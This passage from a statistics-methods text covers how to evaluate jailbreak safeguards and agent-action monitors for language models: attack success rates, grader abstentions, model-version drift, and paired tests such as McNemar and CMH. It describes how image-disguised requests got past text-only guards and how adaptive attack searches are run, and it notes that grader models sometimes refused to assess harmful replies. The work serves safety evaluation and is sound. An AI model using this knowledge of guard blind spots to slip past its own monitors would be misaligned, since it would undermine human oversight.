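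### Refusals the target would have made anyway

A refusal can come from the safeguard or from the target model, and an attack success rate combines the two. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) separated them in *0%, 45%, or 99%*. When one of their guard models blocks a prompt, it replaces the target's reply with a fixed sentence. Replies with that exact sentence are counted as the guard's blocks, and the remaining refusals are the target's. The table shows their results for WildGuard, a text-only guard model, in front of two open-weight models that accept text and images, with 100 harmful prompts per condition.

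| What the guard received | Guard's blocks | Target's refusals | Guard's share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral placeholder, because the request was in an image | 0 | all | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | about 1 | 99% |

The case in the last row cannot happen in a deployed system, since an attacker who disguises a request does not also send the plain version, but it can easily happen in an evaluation. Zhang and colleagues traced the problem to released code that stores only one prompt field and so cannot separate what the attacker sent from what the benchmark lists. They found the same gap in four other test programs. ECSO, one of the defences they examined, re-checks the exchange using a caption of the image. Its largest measured benefit was 63 points when the code gave it the plain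 request, and 3 points, which could be chance, when it received only what the attacker had sent. Two safeguards tested on "the same inputs" may therefore have received quite different text, so the evaluator should log exactly what each one receives.

The guard's share of refusals can overstate its effect. In one of the conditions in the middle row, the guard blocked 28 prompts and the target refused 34 of the other 72, so the guard accounted for 45% of refusals. Without the guard, the target would still have refused those 34, assuming its replies are repeatable, and might have refused some or all of the 28 as well. The guard therefore added between 0 and 28 refusals.

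Running the same prompts without a guard shows how much each guard lowers the attack success rate (ASR). When the request was in an image, attacks on Pixtral-12B succeeded 60% of the time with no guard, 59% and 61% with two text-only guards, and 2% with a guard that also reads images. Such a difference can appear only if the undefended model is vulnerable enough. On Qwen3-VL-8B, only 6% of the image requests succeeded with no guard, so even a perfect guard could have lowered the ASR by no more than 6 points.

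Counting refusals alone would have hidden this. On a third model, one pipeline refused all 100 image requests and another refused 91. The guard that reads images produced 99 of the refusals in the first pipeline, while the text-only guard produced none in the second. Counting false refusals would not have revealed that the text-only guards were inactive either, because a guard that blocks nothing has no false refusals. These guards blocked none of 200 harmless image requests and none of the harmful ones.

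Removing a safeguard also removes whatever comes with it, such as extra text in the prompt or a second round of processing. A placebo arm keeps those and removes only the protective part. For a protective system prompt, the placebo could be a neutral prompt of the same length. If the neutral prompt lowers the ASR just as much, the reduction can't be attributed to the protective instructions. The study by Zhang, Guan and colleagues contains something close to a placebo. Some of its tests attached an unrelated image to the prompt, which could have changed the target's behaviour regardless of the defence. Attaching the image to the undefended model's prompt changed the ASR by between −4 and +6 points, and none of these changes was statistically significant.

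In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests on Vicuna-7B, the improbable-text filter and the early-layer probe never blocked an optimised prompt, so they acted as accidental placebos. Attack success rates were 72% and 75% with these safeguards and 74% with no defence, which suggests that differences of a percentage point or two between separately attacked arms are not meaningful.

### Replies the grader declines to judge

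Many graders are language models with their own safety training, and they sometimes refuse to assess a harmful reply. When Alotaibi and Ahmed graded 8,003 replies, the main grader refused to score 240 of them. These replies were about as long as the others, and none was a refusal by the target. A second grader from a different developer assessed all 240 and judged 167 to be breaches, including 152 of the 197 that came from the main attack, which produces fluent prompts.

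A script that searches the grader's output for a "harmful" verdict will count every abstention as safe. This favours the weaker safeguard, because it lets through more harmful replies for the grader to abstain on. Under the fluent attack, the grader never abstained in the guard model arm, but it abstained on between 25 and 33 of the 300 attempts in every other arm. Counting these abstentions as safe would have lowered the undefended ASR from 74% to 66% and left the guard model's at 3%, reducing the guard model's measured benefit by 8 points.

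Counting declined breaches as safe lowers the TPR in the earlier formula for grader error. If the grader declines 10% of breaches, true breach rates of 60% and 20% become 54% and 18%, and the gap shrinks from 40 points to 36. Dropping the abstentions from the data gives about 57% and 18%, which are closer but still too low. The ranking stays the same as long as the grader declines the same share of breaches under both safeguards. If it declined 20% of the breaches under A and none under B, true rates of 50% and 45% would become 40% and 45%, reversing the ranking.

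The remedy is to record abstentions as a separate category, pass them to a second grader, and report the ASR both with all of them counted as safe and with all counted as breaches. The ASR then ranges from 58% to 67% for the perturbation aggregator and from 66% to 75% for the undefended arm. These ranges overlap slightly, but the aggregator would lose its advantage only if nearly all of its abstentions were breaches and nearly all of the undefended arm's were safe. The second grader's verdicts make this very unlikely.

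Abstentions can also distort the correlation between failures. Counting them as safe would have raised the correlation between two runs of the same attack on the undefended model from 0.62 to 0.685.

A grader can also give different verdicts on the same text. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared 6,474 pairs of gradings in which the same grader received the same text, at a setting that should minimise randomness. The breach label differed in 4.7% of the pairs. If two safeguards both returned the target's replies to 800 prompts unchanged, and the evaluator graded each copy separately, that rate of disagreement would produce about 38 prompts on which one safeguard seemed to fail and the other to hold. Alotaibi and Ahmed avoided this by grading each distinct text five times, taking the majority verdict and reusing it wherever the same text appeared.

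Running the same grader again does not correct errors it makes consistently. The two graders agreed on 78% to 87% of sampled replies from the separate attacks on Vicuna-7B, but on only 66% when each safeguard faced prompts written against the others. The replies were therefore hardest to grade under the fairest design for comparing safeguards.

One of the authors also labelled 618 replies, most of them hard to grade automatically, without knowing which safeguard had produced them or how they had been graded. The author labelled 494 of them as breaches, compared with 402 in the automated labels. Substituting the author's labels raised each safeguard's ASR by at most 6 points. Grading error of this size can't explain the gap between the guard model's 3% and the undefended 74%, but it is large enough to matter when comparing the aggregator's 65% with the undefended rate.

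### Model versions and verdicts in between

Safeguards built on commercial models can change during a test. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested five safeguards for AI agents, which are models that act through tools such as a command line. Each safeguard received 1,119 proposed actions from three collections and decided whether to let them run. One safeguard was a set of 174 text-matching rules, and the other four were language models acting as judges. The correct answer was "block" for 560 actions, "allow" for 379 and "warn" for the rest. No attacker adapted the actions to the safeguards.

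Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for one judge, but Claude Opus 4.8 answered in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those batches, the switch was visible only in the log field that names the model behind each call. The older model judged 79% of the actions to be blocked in one collection, 50% in another and 32% in the third, so a comparison of this judge's performance across collections would have mixed the effect of the model with the effect of the actions.

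Yang had planned to keep only the batches from the version that answered most often. That would have left only 279 of the 560 actions that should be blocked, so Yang kept all the batches and also reported the results separately by version.

Different versions of a model can behave very differently. Claude Sonnet 5 failed to stop 95 of the 560 actions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed to stop only 21. But Sonnet 4.6 also raised false alarms on 76 of the 379 actions that should have been allowed, compared with 4 for Sonnet 5, so its greater strictness may explain much of the difference.

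Factors other than the version also affected the verdicts. In an older test with different instructions and larger batches, the judge, also recorded as Sonnet 4.6, had 38 misses and just 6 false alarms. When Yang had three judges reassess about 100 actions each, one at a time rather than in batches of ten, between 6% and 12% of the verdicts changed from a miss to a catch or the reverse. The information given to the judge matters too. A fifth judge missed 5 of 87 dangerous actions in one collection, but none when it also received a human-written description of each action, which often named the threat.

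Evaluators should request a dated model version, log the version that answers, and keep the instructions and batch size fixed. They should also interleave the tests of different safeguards in random order. If they run all of safeguard A's tests before safeguard B's and the target model changes in between, they will attribute the effect of that change to the safeguard.

The scoring rule has to be the same for every safeguard, and even then it can favour one of them. Yang's judges could answer "review", which passes the action to a person. One judge, recorded as GPT-5.5, did so for 47 of the 560 actions to be blocked, while the other judges did so for 2, 12 and 17 and the rule layer for 3. Yang scored every result twice, counting "review" first as a catch and then as a miss, and reports that this reversed five conclusions. When "review" counted as a miss rather than a catch:

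- GPT-5.5's miss rate rose from 1.4% to 9.8%, and its lead over the next-best judge fell from 51 actions to 6.
- Its failures no longer looked less correlated with those of the other judges.
- Pairing the rules with a judge beat pairing two judges in all 12 comparisons on one collection, up from 6.
- The number of extra catches from adding a fourth judge fell from 21 to 13.
- The apparent benefit of combining judges from different companies halved.

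Several of these findings changed in size but not in direction, so "reversed" is a strong word for them. The older verdicts show a clearer reversal. For each set of three judges, Yang counted how many of the actions they missed would be caught by a further safeguard, then added up the counts. When "review" counted as a miss, the rule layer caught 68 and a fourth judge caught 21. When "review" counted as a catch, the rule layer caught 20 and the fourth judge caught 22.

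The right rule for scoring an escalation depends on whether a person is available to review the actions. If nobody is, an escalation resolves nothing. Chat safeguards that add a warning or ask the user a question raise the same problem. The evaluator should decide how to score such replies when defining the estimand, and report both scores if the deployment isn't settled.

### How hard the attacker tried

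When attackers adapt to each safeguard, a difference in ASR may reflect a difference in attack effort. Alotaibi and Ahmed gave the searches against safeguards a head start, which is realistic because an attacker would reuse prompts that already work. But every defended arm was then attacked using two searches, one without the safeguard and one with it, while the undefended arm was attacked using only the first. The undefended ASR is therefore too low for a fair comparison, which makes the safeguards look less useful than they are.

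This made little difference on Vicuna-7B because the first search's median score was already −0.001, close to the maximum of 0. On Llama-2-7b-chat the median was −1.339, which left plenty of room for a second search to improve the prompts. Attacks on that model succeeded 15% of the time in the undefended arm and 30% of the time against the middle-layer probe. A probe can only block a prompt or let the target answer as usual, so on identical prompts it could raise the success rate only through random variation in the replies. The extra 15 percentage points must therefore come almost entirely from differences in the prompts.

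Two separate searches against the undefended Llama-2 had a correlation of about 0.30. By a rough calculation, a second search would therefore raise the share of requests with at least one success from 15% to about 23%. The searches against the probe did better still, perhaps because they built on the earlier prompts instead of starting over. To make the arms equal, the evaluator can either continue the undefended search from its own final prompts for as long as the defended searches run, or test all the final prompts against every arm.

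Allowing the same number of candidate prompts against each safeguard does not quite equalise effort. The guard model was too slow to check every candidate, so the search ran it only at intervals. The attacker therefore learned less about the guard model than about the faster safeguards, which may have made the guard model look stronger. How the search handles blocked prompts also matters. Alotaibi and Ahmed kept blocked candidates and built later ones from them. If they had discarded the blocked ones, the search would have weakened most against the safeguards that block the most.

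The arms should not share random numbers when the question is about co-failure. Each search makes random choices, so if two safeguards block nothing, searches with the same random numbers will arrive at the same prompts. The safeguards will then appear to fail together only because the evaluator ran the same search twice. The earlier version of Alotaibi and Ahmed's study had this fault. In the later version, they gave every search its own random numbers and found that no more than 2% of the final prompts coincided between any two searches. Sharing random numbers does not cause this problem when the question is which safeguard has the lower ASR, and it may reduce the noise in the difference.

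## Testing which safeguard is breached less often

Even when thresholds, grading and attack effort are equal, two safeguards will rarely have the same ASR on a finite set of inputs. The evaluator has to decide whether the gap is larger than chance would produce, and how large it would be on other inputs of the same kind. If both safeguards received the same inputs, the evaluator needs to know how often they disagreed as well as their ASRs.

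### McNemar's test

Each of $n$ shared inputs has one of four outcomes.

| | Breaches B | Stopped by B |
|---|---|---|
| **Breaches A** | $a$ | $b$ |
| **Stopped by A** | $c$ | $d$ |

The $b + c$ inputs that breach only one of the safeguards are called discordant pairs. The ASRs are $(a+b)/n$ and $(a+c)/n$, so the gap between them is $(b-c)/n$. Inputs that breach both safeguards or neither don't affect the sign of the gap.

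Suppose A and B really have the same ASR. A discordant pair is then equally likely to be a breach of A or a breach of B, like the toss of a fair coin. If the pairs are independent and there are $m = b + c$ of them, $b$ follows a binomial distribution with $m$ tosses and probability one half. The exact two-sided p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one:

$$p = 2\sum_{k=\max(b,c)}^{m}\binom{m}{k}\frac{1}{2^m},$$

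or 1 if the sum gives more than 1. Five discordant pairs can never produce a p-value below 0.05, because even a 5–0 split has a p-value of 0.0625. A 6–0 split has a p-value of 0.031.

For larger $m$ there is a convenient approximation. The number $b$ has mean $m/2$ and variance $m/4$, so

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b - m/2)^2}{m/4} = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, and values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level. This is McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar published in 1947. A common correction replaces $b-c$ with $|b-c|-1$ because counts move in whole steps. Waibl and colleagues used the exact test below 25 discordant pairs and the corrected approximation otherwise.

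Alotaibi and Ahmed compared 300 attempts against undefended Vicuna-7B with 300 against the same model behind the perturbation aggregator. They report that 43 pairs had a breach only without the aggregator and 15 had one only with it. The breach totals for each arm determine how many pairs had two breaches and how many had none.

| | Breaches with aggregator | No breach with aggregator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
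| **Breaches undefended model** | 179 | 43 | 222 |
| **No breach of undefended model** | 15 | 63 | 78 |
| **Total** | 194 | 106 | 300 |

The exact test gives $p = 0.0003$. The approximation gives $28^2/58 = 13.5$ and $p = 0.0002$, or 12.6 and $p = 0.0004$ with the correction.

McNemar's test is also a special case of the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel (CMH) test, which looks for an association between two yes/no variables within groups of observations, called strata, and pools the evidence. Here the two variables are which safeguard ran, A or B, and whether there was a breach. Each input is its own stratum, with one observation for each safeguard. In each stratum, the test compares the number of breaches of A with the number expected if the stratum's breaches were divided between A and B at random.

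- If the input breaches both safeguards or neither, the expected number equals the observed one and its variance is 0. The stratum contributes nothing.
- If the input breaches only one, the expected number for A is ½ and its variance is ¼. The observed number is 1 or 0, so the difference is +½ or −½.

The differences add up to $(b-c)/2$ and the variances to $(b+c)/4$. Dividing the square of the first sum by the second gives McNemar's statistic, $(b-c)^2/(b+c)$. Giving every safeguard the same inputs is therefore the finest possible stratification, so also sorting the inputs by difficulty would add nothing to this test.

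### The size of the gap

A p-value does not measure how much better one safeguard is than another. If the 43 and 15 discordant pairs had come from 3,000 pairs instead of 300, the p-value would be the same, but the gap in breach rates would be 0.9 percentage points instead of 9.3.

Each pair contributes +1, −1 or 0 to the gap. The average contribution is $(b-c)/n$ and the average square is $(b+c)/n$, which gives a standard error of

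$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}.$$

For the aggregator, the standard error is 2.5 points and the 95% confidence interval runs from 4.5 to 14.2 points. An analyst who treated the paired arms as separate samples would get a standard error of 3.7 points, an interval from 2.0 to 16.7, and a p-value of 0.013. The paired interval is narrower because outcomes in the two arms were correlated (0.56). An unpaired comparison would need about 2.3 times as many attempts for the same precision.

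Two systems with the same score can differ in how clearly they trail a third, because the precision of a comparison depends on the number of disagreements. On the 1,100 harmful prompts in the content-moderation test by Waibl and colleagues, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B caught 94.9%, and PolyGuard-Qwen and Ministral 3B each caught 92.9%. PolyGuard-Qwen missed 34 prompts that Qwen3Guard caught and caught 12 that Qwen3Guard missed, so $p = 0.002$. For Ministral 3B the counts were 46 and 25, and $p = 0.018$. The gaps were almost identical (2.0 and 1.9 points), but Ministral 3B disagreed with Qwen3Guard more often in both directions, which makes its gap less certain. At the threshold of 0.005 that Waibl and colleagues used, only PolyGuard-Qwen's gap was significant.

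Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested six safeguards on six open-weight models. For most of the safeguards, they ran the same 100 prompts with and without protection, but they compared the ASRs with a test for separate samples, which doesn't use the pairing. The largest increase in ASR came from SmoothLLM, a safeguard of the same kind as the perturbation aggregator. Attacks on Phi-4 succeeded 24 times without SmoothLLM and 38 times with it ($p \approx 0.03$).

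A paired test requires the discordant counts, which Pratap and colleagues do not report alongside this result. If every prompt that breached the undefended model also breached SmoothLLM, the split would be 14–0 and the exact p-value 0.0001. If no prompt breached both, the split would be 38–24 and the p-value about 0.10. The actual split is probably closer to the first case, because strong prompts tend to succeed in both arms, so the unpaired test probably understates the evidence for a difference. Anyone with the outcome for each prompt could run the paired test in a minute, which is a good reason to publish $b$ and $c$.

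### Pairs that are not independent

In the aggregator example, each pair is two attempts at the same harmful request in the same run of the experiment. Each arm had its own search, so pairing removes differences between requests but not between prompts. The 9.3 points therefore apply to an attacker who retargets.

The 300 pairs also come from only 100 requests, each attacked in three runs. Whether this matters depends on what the evaluator wants to estimate. If the evaluator is interested only in these 100 requests, the only randomness is in the searches and the replies, and separate runs are independent. Usually, though, the 100 requests represent the many others that attackers might make. Then there are only 100 independent draws, and if the aggregator helps on a request in one run, it may well help on the same request in the next.

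The design effect is the factor by which such clustering multiplies the variance of an estimate. For clusters of $m$ observations whose outcomes have correlation $\rho$ within a cluster, it is

$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

With three runs per request, the design effect cannot exceed 3. Even at 3, the interval for the aggregator's advantage would run from 0.9 to 17.8 points, and the p-value would be about 0.03. The real design effect must be smaller because 43 is not a multiple of 3, so the runs cannot have agreed on every request. The aggregator very likely helps on Vicuna-7B, but $p = 0.0003$ overstates the certainty for requests outside the list.

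Alotaibi and Ahmed had a sensible reason to pool the runs, since testing each run separately would yield three p-values, and reporting the smallest would roughly triple the rate of false positives. An evaluator can avoid both this problem and the one pooling creates by averaging the three differences for each request and calculating the standard error from the resulting 100 averages.

Clusters matter much more when an evaluator makes many prompts from a few requests. Waibl and colleagues used two such datasets to test jailbreak detectors. One applies nine kinds of disguise to each of 620 harmful prompts and had a median design effect of 1.8. The other, BET, combines disguises in hundreds of ways but applies them to only ten harmful requests, and its design effect was about 53. BET's more than 8,200 harmful prompts therefore measure a detection rate about as precisely as 155 independent ones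 would. By the formula above, $\rho$ is only about 0.1 in the first dataset and 0.06 in BET, so BET's design effect is large because each request appears more than 800 times.

For paired comparisons, Waibl and colleagues used a clustered version of McNemar's test. Let $d_k$ be the number of prompts from request $k$ that breach only A minus the number that breach only B. With clusters of equal size, the statistic is

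$$\chi^2 = \frac{\left(\sum_k d_k\right)^2}{\sum_k d_k^2}.$$

If every cluster contains one prompt, each $d_k$ is +1, −1 or 0, and the clustered statistic equals McNemar's. Suppose the prompts based on ten requests breach A alone 60 times and B alone 30 times. McNemar's test gives $30^2/90 = 10$ and $p = 0.002$. If the ten values of $d_k$ are 28, 3, 2, 2, 1, 0, 0, −1, −2 and −3, the clustered test gives $900/816 = 1.1$ and $p = 0.29$. Almost all of B's advantage comes from one request, so there is little reason to expect B to do better on a new one.

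Among the five systems with the highest jailbreak detection, the ordinary test separated all ten pairs and the clustered test separated eight. In the other two pairs, GPT-5-nano led gpt-oss-120b by 0.9 points and gpt-oss-120b led Gemini 2.5 Flash by 1.3 points. Even the clustered results deserve some caution, because ten requests are very few for estimating how much results vary between requests.

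Repeating runs on the same inputs does not make up for a small set of prompts. Waibl and colleagues ran most of their content-moderation tests five times and found that accuracy barely changed between runs. The remaining uncertainty came from the limited number of prompts. They note that zero false alarms on 300 harmless prompts is compatible with an actual false-alarm rate of up to 1.3%, and that only more prompts can lower that bound.

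### Comparing several safeguards

With $K$ safeguards on the same inputs, Cochran's Q tests whether they all have the same ASR. Let $T_j$ be the number of inputs that breach safeguard $j$, and $u_i$ the number of safeguards that input $i$ breaches. Then

$$Q = \frac{(K-1)\left[K\sum_j T_j^2 - \left(\sum_j T_j\right)^2\right]}{\sum_i u_i(K-u_i)},$$

which roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with $K-1$ degrees of freedom if the ASRs are equal. Inputs that breach all the safeguards or none add nothing to the denominator. For two safeguards, the numerator is $(b-c)^2$ and the denominator is $b+c$, so Q is McNemar's statistic.

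Suppose 100 inputs meet safeguards A, B and C. Thirty breach all three and 40 breach none. The rest divide as follows.

| Only A | Only B | Only C | A and B | A and C | B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 2 |

Safeguards A, B and C have 52, 44 and 38 breaches, which gives $Q = 592/60 = 9.9$ with $p = 0.007$. At least one safeguard differs from the others, but $Q$ does not show which. Exact McNemar tests give $p = 0.004$ for A against C (18 inputs breach A but not C, and 4 do the reverse), 0.12 for A against B (14 and 6), and 0.24 for B against C (12 and 6).

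Running many pairwise tests raises the chance that at least one is significant by luck. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated four equally good language models answering the same 400 questions. At least one of the six pairwise tests was significant in 19.2% of the simulations, although each test had a 5% threshold. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, reduced this to 4.2%. The same study compared six real models on 1,497 exam questions. Five of the 15 pairs differed at the 5% level, but only three did after correction.

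Holm's method gives the same protection as Bonferroni's and never finds fewer differences. It compares the smallest p-value with $0.05/K$ for $K$ tests, the next with $0.05/(K-1)$, and so on, stopping at the first failure. Alotaibi and Ahmed report p-values of 0.0005, 0.0007, 0.0018, 0.0086 and 0.0375 for the gaps between five assembled stacks and the predictions from their members. Four of these pass the Bonferroni threshold of 0.01, while all five pass Holm's. (These tests also pool three runs per request, so the p-values are probably somewhat too small.)

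The correction depends on which tests the evaluator counts. Waibl and colleagues tested only the ten pairs among the five leading systems, so their significance threshold was 0.005, which Qwen3Guard's lead over PolyGuard-Qwen met. Correcting for all 276 possible pairs would have lowered the threshold to about 0.0002, and the lead would not have been significant. The stricter count has some merit because the five leaders were chosen from the results, but limiting the comparisons in advance is better. A developer who wants to know whether any of six candidates beats the current safeguard needs only six tests, whereas comparing all seven safeguards with each other would take 21.

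Pratap and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons, although their main table contains 30 combinations of a safeguard and a model on single-turn attacks. Correcting for all 30 lowers the significance threshold to 0.0017. SmoothLLM's apparent harm to Phi-4 would meet that threshold only if at most two prompts breached the undefended model but failed against SmoothLLM.

Passing the threshold would not prove that a safeguard caused the difference either. In the same table, DeepSeek-R1 has no breaches without protection and an ASR of 11% with Erase-and-Check, a safeguard that checks shortened versions of the prompt for harmful content. All 11 breaches among the 100 prompts therefore occurred only with the safeguard, which gives a discordant split of 11–0 and $p = 0.001$. But as Pratap and colleagues describe it, Erase-and-Check, like a probe, can only block a prompt or let it through,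 so something else must have caused the extra breaches. The same cause may have contributed to the increase in ASR with SmoothLLM, which weakens the evidence against that safeguard.

### Repeated runs and mixed models

Cochran's Q expects one outcome per safeguard and input. When there are several runs, or when prompts belong to larger groups, a mixed-effects logistic regression can use all the data at once. Alotaibi and Ahmed fitted the model

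$$\log\frac{P(\text{breach})}{1-P(\text{breach})} = \alpha_s + u_i, \qquad u_i \sim N(0,\sigma^2),$$

in which $\alpha_s$ belongs to safeguard $s$ and $u_i$ measures how readily request $i$ produces a breach under any safeguard. They used it to study whether safeguards fail together, but the difference between two values of $\alpha_s$ also compares the safeguards' strength. On Vicuna-7B the estimate of $\sigma$ was 2.73. A request one standard deviation easier for the attacker than average therefore has about 15 times the average odds of a breach.

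The model assumes that changing the safeguard shifts the log odds of a breach by the same amount for every request. This assumption fits the guard model poorly, because the guard model blocked almost everything, however easy it was to get the target to comply, and its failures were less correlated with those of other safeguards than the fitted model predicts. Adding a separate random term for each combination of safeguard and request relaxes the assumption, but estimating that term requires repeated runs.

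It is also easy to omit the random term that most improves precision. Mandujano Reyes first fitted a linear mixed model with a random term for each question's subject but none for the question itself. The standard error of a difference between two models was 1.57 percentage points. Adding the question term reduced it to 1.30, close to the 1.28 from simple paired tests. A subject term cannot account for differences in difficulty between questions in the same subject, so the first analysis lost most of the benefit of testing both models on the same questions. Similarly, when safeguards are compared on disguised prompts, the analysis needs a term for the individual prompt as well as one for the underlying request.

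Correct methods can disagree when a p-value is close to the significance threshold. One of the three differences that had survived correction had a p-value of 0.0034 in the full mixed model, just above the threshold of 0.0033. An evaluator should choose the method before seeing the results.

### Why odds ratios change without confounding

Logistic models report odds ratios. The odds of a breach are the probability of a breach divided by the probability of no breach, and the odds ratio divides the odds under one safeguard by the odds under the other. Suppose input $i$ breaches A with probability $p_A$ and B with probability $p_B$, and the two runs are independent given the input. Then

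$$\frac{P(\text{breaches only A})}{P(\text{breaches only B})} = \frac{p_A(1-p_B)}{(1-p_A)\,p_B},$$

which is the odds ratio for that input. If it is the same for every input, $b/c$ estimates it, however the difficulty of the inputs varies. This is called the conditional odds ratio, because it compares the safeguards on a given input. The CMH method's estimate of one odds ratio shared by all strata also equals $b/c$ when every input is its own stratum.

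In the aggregator example, $b/c$ is $43/15 = 2.9$, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 5.2 if the pairs are independent. The odds ratio calculated from the two overall ASRs is only $(222/78)/(194/106) = 1.6$. Both arms had the same requests in the same numbers, so the difference between these ratios does not mean that pairing corrected confounding in the overall comparison. The difference in ASR is 9.3 points whether or not the analyst uses the pairing.

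A simpler example shows what happened. Half the attacks are strong and half are weak, and both safeguards receive all of them.

| | ASR of A | ASR of B | Difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong attacks | 90% | 80% | 10 points | 2.25 |
| Weak attacks | 20% | 10% | 10 points | 2.25 |
| All attacks | 55% | 45% | 10 points | 1.49 |

The odds ratio is 2.25 within each group but 1.49 overall, even though there is no confounding. Statisticians call this property non-collapsibility. The overall ASR is an average of the two groups' ASRs, but the overall odds are not an average of the groups' odds. Mixing attacks of very different strength brings both overall ASRs closer to 50%, where a gap of 10 points corresponds to a smaller odds ratio. Differences and ratios of ASRs do not have this property. In this example, the ratio of ASRs is 1.125 for strong attacks and 2 for weak ones, and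 the overall ratio of 1.22 lies between them.

An evaluator should therefore not use a change in the odds ratio to decide whether difficulty was a confounder. Odds ratios from different analyses are also hard to compare. One study may report an odds ratio of 1.49 from the overall ASRs and another 2.25 from a mixed model, even if the safeguards behaved identically in both.

### Which measure to report

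Which measure to use depends on what the reader wants to know. The last column gives the results for the aggregator on Vicuna-7B, with intervals calculated assuming the 300 pairs are independent.

| Question | Measure | Aggregator against no safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| How many fewer attacks will succeed, out of every 100 like these? | Paired difference in ASR | 9.3 fewer (4.5 to 14.2) |
| What share of the present breaches will the safeguard prevent? | One minus the ratio of ASRs | 13% |
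| How much does the safeguard change the odds of a breach on a given request? | Conditional odds ratio, $b/c$ | 2.9 times higher without it (1.6 to 5.2) |
| How often does only one of the two arms hold? | The counts $b$ and $c$ | 43 and 15 of 300 |

A developer choosing between safeguards usually needs the first of these, together with both ASRs. The ratio is more informative when breaches are rare, because a fall from 2% to 1% is only one percentage point but halves the number of breaches. The ratio is also very uncertain with so few breaches, so it needs its own interval.

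The conditional odds ratio is mainly useful for analyses that combine strata or repeated runs, and a report should name the variables the ratio is conditional on. The ratio has no natural meaning for two classifiers with fixed thresholds, because each prompt either always gets past such a classifier or never does, and a single prompt therefore has no odds. In that case $b/c$ only compares two counts of prompts, and the counts are easier to understand.

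## Testing for association within groups of similar inputs

McNemar's test treats every input as its own group, so it can only use inputs that both safeguards received. Larger groups are needed if the safeguards received different inputs or some results are missing, in which case an evaluator can compare breach rates among inputs of the same type. They are also needed to test whether safeguards A and B tend to fail together on inputs of similar difficulty. The CMH test can be used for both purposes, with tables of safeguard against outcome in the first case and A's outcome against B's in the second.

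### The statistic and the common odds ratio

Each stratum gives one table of two yes/no variables, X and Y. For stratum $i$, which contains $N_i$ observations, the counts are as follows.

| | Y yes | Y no |
|---|---|---|
| **X yes** | $a_i$ | $b_i$ |
| **X no** | $c_i$ | $d_i$ |

If X and Y are unrelated within the stratum, and the row and column totals stay fixed, the top-left count has mean and variance

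$$E_i = \frac{(a_i+b_i)(a_i+c_i)}{N_i}, \qquad V_i = \frac{(a_i+b_i)(c_i+d_i)(a_i+c_i)(b_i+d_i)}{N_i^2(N_i-1)}.$$

The test adds up the observed counts, the means and the variances over all strata:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{\left(\left|\sum_i a_i - \sum_i E_i\right| - \tfrac12\right)^2}{\sum_i V_i}.$$

The ½ is a continuity correction, like the one in McNemar's test. If there is no association, the statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. Because the test adds the differences before squaring them, small excesses in the same direction add up over many strata, while excesses in opposite directions cancel.

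William Cochran proposed the approach in 1954. *Combination of results from several 2 x 2 contingency tables* (Radhakrishna, 1965) describes it as a weighted average of the differences between two treatments across the tables. *Statistical Aspects of the Analysis of Data From Retrospective Studies of Disease* (Mantel and Haenszel, 1959) uses the exact variance, which has $N_i^2(N_i-1)$ in the denominator where the large-sample version has $N_i^3$. The difference is trivial in a stratum of 100, but in a stratum of two, such as a matched pair, the large-sample version halves the variance and so doubles the statistic.

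Mantel and Haenszel also proposed the usual estimate of the common odds ratio:

$$\text{OR}_{MH} = \frac{\sum_i a_i d_i/N_i}{\sum_i b_i c_i/N_i}.$$

This is a weighted average of the strata's odds ratios, $a_id_i/b_ic_i$, with weights $b_ic_i/N_i$. It equals 1 exactly when the observed and expected totals agree, because $a_i - E_i = (a_id_i - b_ic_i)/N_i$. Breslow and Day write in *Classical Methods of Analysis of Grouped Data* that the estimate works with empty cells and remains reliable with many small strata. The p-value needs more data, so they recommend checking that the expected total, $\sum E_i$, is at least 5 away from both the smallest and the largest values that the row and column totals allow. If it isn't, an exact test is safer.

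### Safeguards that met different inputs

To compare breach rates, let X be the safeguard (A or B) and Y be whether the input breached it. In one version of the earlier red-team example, A was the better safeguard but received most of the strong attacks. A let through 40 of 80 strong attacks and 1 of 20 weak ones, while B let through 12 of 20 strong attacks and 8 of 80 weak ones.

| | Strong | Weak | Sum |
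|---|---|---|---|
| Breaches of A, $a_i$ | 40 | 1 | 41 |
| Expected, $E_i$ | 41.6 | 1.8 | 43.4 |
| Variance, $V_i$ | 4.03 | 1.32 | 5.36 |
| $a_id_i/N_i$ | 3.20 | 0.72 | 3.92 |
| $b_ic_i/N_i$ | 4.80 | 1.52 | 6.32 |

The overall ASRs of 41% and 20% give an odds ratio of 2.8, which makes A look much worse. But the common odds ratio within groups is $3.92/6.32 = 0.62$, which favours A. The test statistic is only $1.9^2/5.36 = 0.67$ ($p = 0.41$), so there isn't enough evidence to conclude that A is better, but A no longer looks worse.

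The uneven allocation also reduced precision. Mantel and Haenszel measure the information in a stratum by $n_An_B/(n_A+n_B)$, where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of observations for each safeguard. The red team's allocation gives 16 per stratum, or 32 in total. Sending 50 strong and 50 weak attacks to each safeguard would have given a total of 50. A stratum in which only one safeguard ran contributes no information, however many inputs it contains.

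The unplanned switch between Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in one of Yang's judges is a real example. Of the 560 actions that should be blocked, Opus 4.8 missed 35 of the 281 it answered (12.5%) and Opus 5 missed 24 of 279 (8.6%), counting "review" verdicts as catches. The actions came from three collections: an internal benchmark used to tune the rule layer, an "independent" collection that the same project wrote later, and an "external" collection about cloud systems and infrastructure. The misses per collection below follow from the rates and correlations that Yang reports.

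| Collection | Answered by Opus 4.8 | Answered by Opus 5 | Misses, both versions | Expected misses of Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | 41 | 88 | 11 | 3.5 |
| Independent | 171 | 173 | 47 | 23.4 |
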